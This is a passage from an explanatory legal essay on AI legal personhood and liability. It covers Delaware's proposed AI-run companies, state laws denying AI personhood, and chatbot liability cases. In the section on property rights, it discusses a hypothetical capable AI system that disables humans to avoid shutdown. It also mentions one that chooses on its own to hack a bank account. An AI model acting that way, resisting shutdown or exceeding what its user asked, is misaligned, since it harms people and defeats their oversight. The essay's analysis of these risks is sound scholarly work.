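His second reason is that many entities may run on the same AI model. Insurance works well when accidents are independent. If 1,000 businesses each have a separate 1% chance per year of causing $10 million of harm, about ten accidents happen in a typical year, and premiums of $100,000 each raise the $100 million needed. If all 1,000 instead share a model, and the 1% is the chance of a defect that makes them all fail together, the average loss is the same, but a year in which they fail costs $10 billion, a hundred times the annual premiums.

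The model's developer can best prevent such a failure, but Zucca argues that it bears only a small fraction of the harm under current rules. He compares the arrangement to securitisation, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells them to investors. The developer resembles the lender, and the victims resemble investors who cannot price the risk they hold. Lenders in these deals must keep at least 5% of the risk, but Zucca concludes that a developer would have to bear nearly all the losses that the AI entities could not pay.

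Capital rules borrowed from insurance would not solve this either. Insurers commonly have to hold enough capital to stay solvent in 99.5% of years, which gives them almost no incentive to prevent a disaster that happens once in a thousand years.

Zucca thinks limited liability for AI entities could work if courts added together the liabilities of all entities under common control, if developers paid for harm from defects in their models and held capital to cover it, and if regulators judged capital rules partly by the incentives they create. His argument is theoretical, so he explains what owners would gain by splitting a business but not how many would do it.

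### Delaware's AI-run companies

Delaware, the legal home of nearly 2.3 million businesses, may soon test some of these arguments. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) describe a plan for a new kind of company managed by an AI agent. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the project with the state. They argue that AI agents will do business regardless of the law, and that a company with its own assets and records would give injured people a party to sue. They expect the activity to move offshore if the United States does not provide for such companies.

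The draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 2 June. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that nobody had introduced it in the legislature by 19 November. Under the bill, an "artificial intelligence company" (AIC) could sue, be sued and carry on any lawful business except banking. It would have one owner, either a human or a Delaware company or similar entity. An AI agent would manage the company and keep a record of every action the agent took. The scheme would begin as a 30-month trial, with a committee deciding who may take part.

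The drafters also had to decide what such a company knows and intends. In *Lennard's*, the 1915 shipping case, Viscount Haldane looked for a person whose fault counted as the company's own, but an AIC might have no such person. Under the draft, courts would therefore presume that the agent and the company know any fact the agent holds or can derive from its training. They would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. With these presumptions, courts would not have to decide whether the agent really has a mind.

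*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), which argues against AI personhood, contends that the Delaware plan would in practice give the AI agent the rights of a corporation. Legally, those rights would belong to the company. The agent would own nothing, and the company's owner would choose the agent and could change its training or dissolve the company. In Alexander and colleagues' terms, the company would be a fictional person, like any other company, and the agent would remain a thing. But Hoel and Aguirre have a point about daily business, since no human would need to approve the company's contracts or lawsuits.

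One aim is to protect the owner. The principal drafter, corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, compared the AIC to a limited liability company in an interview with the local news outlet Spotlight Delaware (2026). When the interviewer asked whether an AIC might run a small nuclear power plant, he said "fair enough", but added that he did not think a company would do that in the real world.

The owner would still be liable for using the company to commit fraud or wilfully violate the law. The drafters define wilful violations to include those the owner should have recognised. The owner would also be liable for knowingly or carelessly letting the company act outside its stated purpose, and could lose some protection if the company was short of capital when it caused the harm.

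The capital test would not necessarily make the delivery business buy its precaution. The draft leaves the minimum to the Secretary of State. If the minimum were $1 million, the company would need $1 million in cash, and its assets would have to exceed its liabilities by more than $1 million. A small chance of a future accident probably does not count as a liability until the accident happens. The company must also have "sufficient capital" for its line of business, which, read strictly, might force the owner to put in more money. On a lax reading, the company could pass the test and still gain by skipping the precaution.

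Another provision could undermine the owner's protection. The owner must keep adding money so that the company remains adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce this duty. Read literally, the provision would require the owner to add more than $9 million if a company with $1 million faced a $10 million judgment. Yet the draft also protects the owner from liability for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", so a court would have to reconcile the two provisions. Even if the victims won that argument, the owner might itself be a company with few assets, although applicants would have to prove they had adequate capital when they applied.

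Outside experts disagree about whether the draft protects owners too little or too much. Jenkins (2026), who writes about corporate law, reports that Ann Lipton has questioned whether an AIC would protect its owner as intended, and asks why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the protection is too generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October to demand documents and warned of possible federal legislation. Delaware also has a financial stake, since companies' taxes and fees supply about a third of its revenue.

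During the trial, the committee's control over admission would limit the splitting that worries Zucca. Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to make the AIC a permanent part of Delaware law if the trial goes well. The danger of splitting would be greater if anyone could then form an AIC for a small fee.

### Property as a reason to keep the law

The AI entity discussed so far behaves like a company that wants to save money. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein consider a more alarming case, in which a capable AI system has its own goals and they conflict with human goals.

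Salib and Goldstein model the relationship between people and an AI system as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. People have a reason to switch the system off before it harms them, and the system has a reason to disable them first. A peace agreement would not help, because an AI system without rights cannot enforce a promise or keep what it earns. They therefore propose giving such systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for harm. The system could then profit from years of trade with people, and it would lose those profits if it attacked them.

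The argument depends on the system valuing future trade more than what it could take by force, which becomes less likely as the system grows more powerful. As the delivery example suggests, an AI system with $1 million to lose also has little reason to avoid a $10 million accident, so the threat of losing property works best on rich systems. But Hoel and Aguirre fear wealthy, independent AI systems. They argue that almost any rights for AI, including the right to run companies without humans, would lead step by step to people losing power. They recommend that a human always control an AI system, that every system be registered, and that courts be able to read the reasons for its decisions.

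A related worry is that an AI system with rights could no longer be switched off. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) attribute this worry to the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, the historian Yuval Harari and the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman. Alexander and Simon reply that American courts already balance one person's rights against the safety of others. They find that the law might not permit permanent deletion, but would allow a reversible shutdown that preserves the system's data in almost every dangerous situation. This addresses the worry about the off-switch more fully than it addresses Hoel and Aguirre's objection, since an AI system could gain wealth and influence without ever giving anyone grounds to suspend it.

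### Which arguments need a humanlike machine

None of these reasons for giving AI legal personality requires the system to seem human. Quinn describes Luna, an AI agent that manages a shop in San Francisco, sets its prices and hires its staff. Luna has a name and writes updates for the shop's blog, but the question of who pays for its mistakes would be the same for a nameless program that traded shares. The liability gap arises because a system acts unpredictably, and the analogy with companies rests on convenience. Salib and Goldstein's proposal requires something like a mind, because the system must pursue goals and respond to incentives, but it could do both without seeming human.

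Other arguments for legal personality rest on moral worth. If a machine could suffer, or had the capacities that make human beings matter, denying it rights could be unjust. Samir Chopra and Laurence White wrote that refusing personality to autonomous AI agents would be "a chauvinistic preservation of a special status for biological creatures like us", a view that the essay *Tool or Colleague?* quotes and disputes. People who argue from moral worth usually want AI to have more than a company's powers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation whose president is Aguirre, distinguishes the "thin" personhood of companies from the "thick" personhood of citizens, which adds political rights such as the vote.

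Hoel and Aguirre accept that consciousness could in principle justify the kind of personhood humans have, but only if it belongs to a single, lasting subject whose experiences can be good or bad for it. They think current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious at all, given how they are built. They argue that even if these systems were conscious, it would be the wrong kind of consciousness, partly because they work more like swarms than individuals.

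In principle, a machine's moral worth depends on what it is, not how it seems. But nobody can observe consciousness directly, and people easily judge by a humanlike manner instead. In 2017 Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot, and Tokyo granted residency to a chatbot in the character of a seven-year-old boy. Chesterman calls these publicity stunts and describes Sophia as essentially a chatbot with a silicone face. Neither government chose a more capable system without a human persona, such as a trading algorithm.

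Alexander and colleagues argue that how AI systems appear matters for legal coherence, even if the systems feel nothing. Coherence requires that the rules of a legal system make sense together. As AI systems become more intelligent, independent and humanlike, they argue, courts will find it harder to treat them as things without issuing contradictory rulings, for instance when people want to marry companion robots or name them as heirs. They tentatively conclude that some advanced future systems might fit best under "legal identity", the status of natural persons. Fictional personhood, in their view, would solve some problems but create others.

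One reply to their argument is that legislators could change the rules on marriage or inheritance without making the machine a person. Accepting the argument would also give developers an odd kind of influence over the law, since companies that design AI systems to attract attachment would help create the pressure to change it. Hoel and Aguirre likewise list anthropomorphic design among the forces that will increase demands for AI rights, and Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, expects AI systems themselves to make such demands. At least four American states already have laws that deny AI personhood.

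## Laws declaring that AI is not a person

Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed exclusion laws, which bar AI systems from being legal persons. All four laws are short, and none specifies who pays when an AI system causes harm. Legislators in other states have drafted longer bills that also deny that AI is conscious, and the Ohio and Missouri bills contain liability rules that could change the outcome of a lawsuit.

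### From rivers to machines

The first exclusion law, Idaho's, was mainly about nature and animals. In 2019, voters in Toledo, Ohio, gave Lake Erie legal rights so that residents could sue polluters on its behalf, though a federal court later struck the measure down. Tammy Nichols, a Republican in the Idaho House, told colleagues in 2022 that groups were using personhood to limit access to natural resources, according to East Idaho News' *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'*. Liebman (2026) reports in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that farmers had raised the issue with Nichols because they feared livestock would gain legal personality. Nichols' main example involving machines was a planned robot brothel in Houston, where she believed the robots were about to get workers' rights. Liebman found that the city had banned the business and saw no sign that anyone had suggested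 giving the robots rights.

Nichols had to rewrite her bill within a week of its first hearing. The original denied personhood to "animals", which include human beings, and to "inanimate objects", which arguably include companies. The new version covered only "nonhuman" animals and preserved the status of companies. It passed by 50 votes to 17 in the House and 30 to 5 in the Senate, according to the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022). But Justia's *Section 5-346* (2023) protects only entities that Idaho recognised before 1 July 2022. Read literally, it does not protect a company founded in 2023, although a court is unlikely to call a company an inanimate object.

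North Dakota followed in 2023. The sponsor, Cole Christensen, had read an article about nature as a legal person and another about AI systems as inventors. His original bill would also have denied personhood to companies and government bodies, except those that already existed. The Senate's judiciary committee replaced it with a change to the state code's definition of "person". Under the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023), the term excludes environmental elements, AI, animals and inanimate objects. Liebman does not count this as a ban, because it defines a word in the state's statutes but does not forbid anyone to grant AI legal status. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts it as a ban, but Liebman's reading fits the text better.

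Utah's 2024 law goes furthest, forbidding courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature itself to grant or recognise legal personhood for eleven categories of things, including AI, weather and astronomical objects. Campaigners had been seeking legal rights for the shrinking Great Salt Lake, and the bill's sponsor, Walt Brooks, accused environmentalists of using personhood "as a weapon". The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, sued in January 2025, arguing in part that the law violated the separation of powers. A trial court dismissed the case that May because it was not a dispute the court could decide, so the constitutional question remains open.

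Tennessee's law is the first of the four to deal only with machines. LegiList's *SB 837* shows that the bill originally also defined "life" and "human being", and that the second definition included the unborn from fertilisation. The Senate removed those definitions in April 2026 and kept a clarification that "person" does not include AI, an algorithm, software, hardware or any machine. The bill became law the same month. The bill-tracking site FastDemocracy lists the votes as 93 to 2 and 26 to 6.

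Oklahoma nearly became the fifth state to pass such a law. Its House approved a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but the bill stalled in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). The sponsor, Cody Maynard, said he might bring back some of its ideas. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, announced a bill in September that would declare that AI is not a person and stop people from using it to avoid criminal liability. By then, legislators in 12 states had introduced bills denying AI personhood, according to AI Frontiers.

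Support has also broadened since the Idaho and Utah laws passed. By Liebman's count, Republicans voted 162 to 5 for those laws and Democrats voted 34 to 3 against them. The House votes in Tennessee and Oklahoma were nearly unanimous, which suggests that many of the earlier opponents objected to the clauses on nature and animals, not the one on AI.

### Bills that also deny AI consciousness

The newer bills declare AI systems "nonsentient", meaning unable to feel. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, sponsored by Thaddeus Claggett, would declare them nonsentient for all purposes of state law. It would void any marriage to an AI system and any appointment of one as a company's officer, director or manager. The rule on appointments would prevent an Ohio version of Delaware's proposed AI-run company. Missouri's bills have similar clauses. Wisconsin's AB 959, which failed, would have declared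 that AI systems are not conscious, sentient or self-aware, and barred them from marrying or holding any other rights or responsibilities.

AI systems could not own property under the Ohio bill either. Anything an AI system generated or managed would belong to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". The developer, deployer and operator could be three different companies, and the bill does not rank them, so all three might claim a profitable invention made by an AI agent.

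The liability clauses matter more to someone who has been hurt. Ohio's bill would make "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for any harm from an AI system, even if somebody had misused it. The clause does not mention carelessness, so on a literal reading an office worker who used a chatbot carefully could be liable for its mistakes. But under another clause, an owner's failure to supervise a system "may constitute negligence". That clause would add little if owners were always liable, so a court might well read the whole scheme as requiring fault.

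Developers seem to get better treatment than owners. They could be liable if a defect in the system's design, construction or instructions caused the harm, but a user's misuse would not make them liable without proof of negligence or a design defect. However, the bill defines "owner" to include anyone who "creates" an AI system, so a victim could argue that the developer is also an owner and bears the wider responsibility. The developer would answer that this reading would leave the separate rule for developers without a purpose.

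In the earlier example of a teenager who comes to harm after months of talking with a chatbot, the teenager is a user who "employed the AI", so the company could argue that the bill makes the victim responsible. The family could reply that the company operating the chatbot is an owner and that the chatbot's design was defective. The bill's reference to "principles of product liability" might help them argue that a chatbot is a product. But the bill does not specify how to divide responsibility between an owner and a user, and that division could decide the case.

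Ohio's bill would also make it harder to reach a parent company. A victim who wanted to hold one liable for breaches of these rules would have to prove one of three things:

- The parent deliberately left a subsidiary short of money to avoid paying damages.
- It used its corporate structure to hide or deflect liability.
- It directly controlled decisions about the AI while trying to shelter behind layers of companies.

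An owner who split a delivery fleet among ten poorly funded companies would therefore avoid liability unless the victims could prove such a motive or scheme. A later clause forbids companies to use limited liability to evade responsibility for direct harm from AI, so the two provisions are in tension. The original version of the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* listed the same three situations as cases in which a court may hold a parent company liable, but a House committee removed them.

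The committee's version, the Missouri House of Representatives' *House Bill Nos. 1746 & 1769*, would protect companies in another way. A company would be exempt from punitive damages (money awarded to punish the defendant) and criminal responsibility, even for gross negligence, if it followed the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework for managing AI risks or state standards based on that framework. Victims could still recover their losses, but they could not use the threat of a much larger award in settlement negotiations.

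Parts of the Missouri text seem unfinished. One clause reads "nor shall wrongdoing by the developer impute liability to the developer", where the second "developer" should presumably be "deployer". The committee also excluded people who give their systems away under an approved open-source licence from the definition of "developer", but they might still be liable as deployers, because that term covers anyone who "creates" a system.

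Both bills would also stop a company from shifting blame to its AI system, which tort law already prevents. These clauses would not stop jurors from shifting blame to the user or the victim, as mock jurors often did, and a rule that names the user as a responsible party might encourage this shift.

### The sponsors' reasons

Many sponsors give religious reasons. Claggett has cited the doctrine of *imago Dei*, that only humans are made in God's image, and told reporters that a donkey's ability to speak would not make it human. Maynard argued that people's rights come from their Creator, while "machines are created by man", according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards* (2026). Letters in the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *2023 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2023) also describe human rights as God-given. Religious groups in the state disagreed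 about the original bill, which the North Dakota Family Alliance supported and the Catholic Conference opposed.

The other common reason for these laws is accountability. Maynard wanted to make sure that "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI", as quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. An electrical engineer had warned North Dakota's legislators in 2023 that an AI person without a bank account could do harm while its builder faced no consequences. People can share this worry whatever they believe about souls or consciousness, and it is close to Chesterman's objection to AI persons that own nothing.

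Some evidence suggests that humanlike AI prompted the later bills. Maynard mentioned people trying to marry AI companions and asking whether the systems were sentient, and he filed his bill alongside another that would keep companion chatbots away from minors. In Tennessee, Michele Reneau, one of the sponsors, cited chatbots on ballots, AI chief executives and the suicides of people who had become attached to chatbots, according to the Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). She said these happened in "the last 12 months", but the bill dated from February 2025, so some of them may better explain why the sponsors pressed for a vote in 2026 than why they wrote the bill.

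Missouri's drafters defined "emergent properties" as unprogrammed behaviour that "appears to mimic human sentience", but never used the term again.

Perceived personhood motivates these laws but does not determine which AI systems they cover. They apply equally to a companion chatbot that professes love and to a nameless program that trades shares, so a developer does not change its legal position under them by adding or removing a humanlike feature.

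### Whether the laws are premature

Critics object that legislators are settling an open scientific question. In The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, Tony Rost accepts that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but objects that the bills contain no way to revisit the matter. He suggests that they expire after ten years unless renewed, or that a finding by a body such as the National Academies trigger a review. He also fears that officials will treat the question as closed, as happened after Congress in 1996 barred a health agency from using research money to promote gun control. Federal funding for gun research then fell by 96%, although the law had not banned the research. The comparison is weak because, as Rost concedes, the AI bills do not concern research money.

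This objection applies to the Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin bills. The four enacted laws address legal status, not consciousness, a distinction Rost's essay blurs. Supporters of the longer bills could reply that "nonsentient" is only an instruction to state officials, just as calling a company a person does not imply it is alive. Claggett has made that defence harder by predicting that AI will "forever and always be non-sentient".

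If there were good evidence that some AI systems suffer, legislators could one day protect those systems from cruelty, as they protect animals. A law that only denies AI legal personhood would not prevent this, but a clause declaring that AI is not sentient would contradict the reason for the protection.

Another criticism is that the laws merge natural and juristic personhood. Brooks said Utah's bill identified personhood with "a human being, and that's it", although Utah, like every other state, treats companies as persons. In Idaho, Senator Michelle Stennett asked why companies should be persons if other non-human things could not be, and Liebman thinks Nichols missed her point. The confusion matters because the arguments about each kind of personhood differ. Human dignity is a reason to deny an AI system the right to marry or vote, but it has little bearing on whether the system could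 hold a fund to pay its victims.

Utah's statute avoids this confusion because it defines legal personhood to cover both the rights and duties of an individual and those of other legal persons. A legislator may reasonably reject both. AI Frontiers prefers narrower bans, such as on marriage or voting, which would address some of the public's fears while leaving room for a limited status designed to impose liability.

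The criticism that the laws change little is largely right for now. No American court has recognised an AI system as a legal person. The laws mainly stop judges from doing so in future, which seems unlikely anyway, since courts have repeatedly told campaigners for animal personhood to take their case to the legislature. The criticism is also hard to square with Rost's claim that the laws close the question permanently. A later legislature can repeal any of them by an ordinary vote, although old statutes often survive because nobody gets round to repealing them.

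Supporters reply that waiting is riskier. Hoel and Aguirre call the current position unstable, because they expect demands for AI rights to grow. Banning AI personhood early does have one advantage. Repealing a ban would harm nobody who had relied on it, whereas withdrawing legal status from AI systems that already owned property and owed money would harm their creditors and customers. This argument supports the short laws better than the long ones, since preventing AI personhood does not require a declaration about sentience or new protection for parent companies.

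Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, also opposes legal personality for AI, but told SAN that the issue is not the most pressing problem. He would rather states settle whether a chatbot is a product or a service, which would spare an injured person's lawyer a lot of work.

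## Who answers for what an AI system does

A law that excludes AI systems from legal personhood prevents them from becoming defendants, but a company can still blame its AI system in its own defence. The best-known attempt was by an airline in a dispute over a refund of a few hundred dollars.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died in Ontario, Jake Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. He asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept claims after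 the trip.

Moffatt bought full-price tickets for both directions and applied for the refund on 17 November, well within the 90 days. Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails for months. In February 2023, when Moffatt sent a screenshot of the conversation, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but they could not agree on a refund. Moffatt turned down a $200 coupon and, without a lawyer, took the claim to the tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia.

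Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline did not explain why and was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". The much-quoted "separate legal entity" phrase is his summary of the argument, although a BBC report attributed it to the airline. The airline's actual argument would have failed even if a human employee had given the information, because a business is generally liable for what its employees tell customers in the course of their work.

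Rivers held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. He then applied the usual Canadian test for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which somebody relies. Moffatt had to show that:

- the airline owed a duty of care;
- its statement was untrue or misleading;
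- it made the statement carelessly;
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it; and
- Moffatt lost money as a result.

The airline owed a duty of care because it was selling Moffatt a service, and Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline mainly argued that the correct information was one click away. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, or why the linked page deserved more trust than the chatbot. The airline also relied on the terms of its contract but never produced them.

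He awarded the difference between the fares Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fares, which he put at 650.88 Canadian dollars. With interest and tribunal fees, the total came to $812.02. (Two slips of $10 in his arithmetic both favoured the airline, so Moffatt should have received $20 more.)

This small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a comment on the case, describes it as reaffirming a well-established principle. But Rivers's reasoning matters for later cases because he based liability on the airline's own carelessness. The airline had offered no information about the kind of chatbot it used, so it could hardly show that it had been careful. A company with good records of testing and correcting its chatbot might have a defence. It would not have that defence if a human employee had carelessly given the same advice, since an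 employer is liable for an employee's negligence however carefully it hired and trained that person. Treating a chatbot as part of a website can therefore leave a customer worse off than treating it like an employee would.

The chatbot's conversational manner played no part in Rivers's reasoning. It could matter in another case if a customer argued that relying on a chatbot was reasonable because it seemed like a knowledgeable employee. However, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that people did not entrust more to a chatbot that seemed more human, so a court might want evidence beyond the chatbot's design.

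### Why software is not a legal agent

The word "agent" causes some confusion because in law an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. The agent can make contracts that bind the principal and owes the principal duties such as loyalty. The law treats software as a thing, a tool of whoever uses it, so software cannot agree to anything or owe a duty.

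Making software a legal agent might even help companies avoid liability. A principal is generally not bound when an agent exceeds its authority, unless the principal made the agent appear to have that authority. A company could then argue that its chatbot had exceeded its authority whenever it promised a customer too much. That argument makes little sense if the chatbot is a tool, just as a shop could not claim that its price labels lacked authority.

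Electronic contracting raises the reverse problem. Because a contract requires two parties to agree, a company might try to escape a bad purchase by arguing that no human there had agreed to it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act prevents this by letting two programs form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did. A shop whose purchasing program orders 1,000 umbrellas instead of 100 is therefore normally bound, although the ordinary rules on mistakes might help it if the seller must have noticed the error. The Act calls such programs "electronic agents", an unfortunate name because they are not agents in the legal sense.

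A company that supplies software can be a legal agent, however, because the law treats a company as a person. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California considered this possibility in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024). Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and that all of them had rejected him. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Another was for a job whose requirements allegedly matched those of the contract work he was doing for the same company.

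Workday replied that federal discrimination law did not cover it because it only sold software. But the statutes define an employer to include "any agent of" an employer, and Lin ruled that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was one. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that this theory requires customers to have delegated part of their hiring to Workday. Lin refused to draw an "artificial distinction between software decisionmakers and human decisionmakers" because she thought it could gut the discrimination laws. The possible agent was Workday rather than its program, and treating the program as the agent would not have given Mobley anyone new to sue.

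Lin was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she assumed that Mobley's allegations were true. She dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged that Workday intended employers to use its tools to discriminate. She kept his claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group regardless of intent. This distinction is likely to recur in AI cases. A claim that requires intent needs a human being whose intent counts as the company's, as in the *Lennard's* shipping case, but other claims can succeed without anyone finding a mind behind the decision.

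The lawsuit has since grown. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that Workday, which is based in California, argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge called this argument "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of every other state and country instead. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that the court let the California claims proceed in June 2026.

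### Statutes that close the defence

Within weeks of the *Moffatt* decision, Utah's legislators passed a law that stops companies from blaming AI for some violations. It took effect on 1 May 2024. Under the current version, the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* chapter (2025), a company accused of breaking certain statutes cannot defend itself by showing that generative AI "made the violative statement" or "undertook the violative act", or that somebody used AI to further the violation. The rule covers only statutes that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces, so it would apply to a shop whose chatbot deceived customers about a price, but not to an ordinary negligence claim over an injury.

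Utah law now counts a system as generative AI only if it is "designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer". The original version, the Utah Code's *Generative artificial intelligence* section (2024), covered systems that interacted with a person by text, audio or visual communication. A program that set unlawful prices without conversing with consumers would fall outside the current definition. The exclusion probably makes little difference in practice, because a company that uses such a program has no general right to blame it for the violation either.

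California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, is broader. It bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law defines AI by a system's ability to infer outputs from inputs, with varying autonomy, and does not mention conversation, so the same rule applies to a chatbot with a name and a trading program without one.

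The bill was largely a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 316* (2025), reports that there were no examples of defendants succeeding with this defence and cites *Moffatt* as an attempt. One of the bill's sponsors, the Organization for Social Media Safety, did not want to spend decades litigating whether the defence would work.

The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence about an AI system, including evidence on whether the harm was foreseeable. Legislators responded with amendments in September 2025 that clarified which defences and evidence remained available, according to a later California Legislature analysis, *AB 316* (2025). Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and may present evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".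 A defendant might argue that the AI system is itself an "entity", but a court would probably reject this because it would bring back the argument that the statute forbids.

These exceptions leave companies considerable room to defend themselves. If the mock trial over the neighbour's deleted business records were a real Californian case, the company could not argue that the system had acted by itself. But it could use much the same facts to argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen the deletion, or it could argue that the restaurant owner who used the system had been careless. The neighbour would still have to prove every part of the claim. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, said the bill would not make cases easier to prove. The gap that worried the European Parliament in 2017 remains for accidents that nobody could reasonably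 have foreseen.

Adrielle Camuel's proposal in Kentucky would extend the ban on defendants blaming an AI system to criminal cases, as Buczek (2026) reports in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*. Simple cases need no new law, because someone who tells an AI system to hack a bank account intends the hacking and is using the system as a tool.

In the harder case, which one of Carro and Lagnado's stories describes, the user asks only for money and the AI system chooses on its own to hack. Many crimes require intent or at least knowledge, and this user may have had neither. A rule against using AI as a shield would not remove that requirement unless the bill's final wording also made it a crime to run such a system recklessly.

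### Dividing the fault

Barring a company from blaming its AI system leaves open who should take the blame instead. Colorado partly answered this question when it replaced its 2024 AI Act, which had been billed as the country's first comprehensive AI law. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, after mounting concern about overregulation (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

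The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies from 1 January 2027 to automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans, housing and health care. When somebody sues over such a decision under the state's discrimination laws, the court must divide fault "among deployers and developers based on their relative fault". The AI system gets no share, and the person who suffered the discrimination gets one only if existing law already provides for it.

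A developer is liable only if the tool materially influenced the decision and the deployer used it in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. If Mobley's case arose under this rule, Workday could not avoid liability by arguing that the employers made the final decision, because its customers had bought the tool to screen applicants. It would pay only for its share of the fault, unless existing law made it liable for the whole. The statute also voids contract terms that would make one company cover liability for the other's part in the discrimination, so a large vendor could not shift its share onto a small employer.

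Colorado's statute is one of the few rules that can favour a conversational design. It exempts technology that communicates with consumers in natural language to inform them, answer questions or generate content. The exemption applies only if nobody markets or intends the system for important decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids that use. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so a friendly persona would not exempt a chatbot that an employer used to reject applicants.

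Ordinary injury claims have no equivalent rule, and the difference can be expensive. Suppose a victim loses $100,000 and a juror initially puts 10% of the fault on the victim, 40% on the operator, 20% on a careless user and 30% on the AI system. The AI's share then has to go somewhere:

| Who takes the AI's 30% | Victim | Operator | User | Victim can claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 10% | 70% | 20% | $90,000 |
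| All three, in proportion | 14.3% | 57.1% | 28.6% | about $85,700 |
| User | 10% | 40% | 50% | $90,000 |
| Victim | 40% | 40% | 20% | $60,000 |

If the operator answers for its system as an employer answers for an employee, the victim can claim $90,000 of the $100,000 in damages. If the juror instead spreads the AI's 30% share among the other three parties in proportion to their fault, the victim's share rises from 10% to 10/70, or 14.3%, and the claim falls to about $85,700. The victim loses about $4,300 even though their conduct is the same.

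If the AI's share moves to the user, the victim still has a claim for $90,000, but the operator owes only $40,000 of it. If the user has no money and the state makes each defendant pay only its own share, the victim collects $40,000, compared with $70,000 if the operator had taken on the AI's share. Mock jurors made each of these choices about where the AI's share should go.

The proportional method resembles a rule that a minority of American states use to divide the share of a defendant who cannot pay. This seems reasonable for a bankrupt driver, whom neither the victim nor the other defendants chose. It is harder to justify for an AI system that the operator chose to use and the victim perhaps never touched. The comparison with an employee also has a weakness, because a program cannot be negligent. If the law consistently treats software as a tool, the AI has no fault to reassign. A juror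 who blamed the system would have to ask who should have tested, restricted or stopped it, and the answer would often be the operator or the developer, but sometimes the user.

AB 316 does not specify which method California courts must use, and Utah's rule does not cover most injury claims. The choice matters most in states where a victim with half the fault collects nothing. If a juror assigned 40% of the fault to the victim and 30% to the AI system, dividing the system's share proportionally would raise the victim's share to 57%, and the victim would collect nothing. If the jury were instructed to count the system's conduct as the operator's, the victim's share would stay at 40%, and the victim would collect $60,000 of $100,000 in damages.

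## Whether a chatbot is a product, a service or speech

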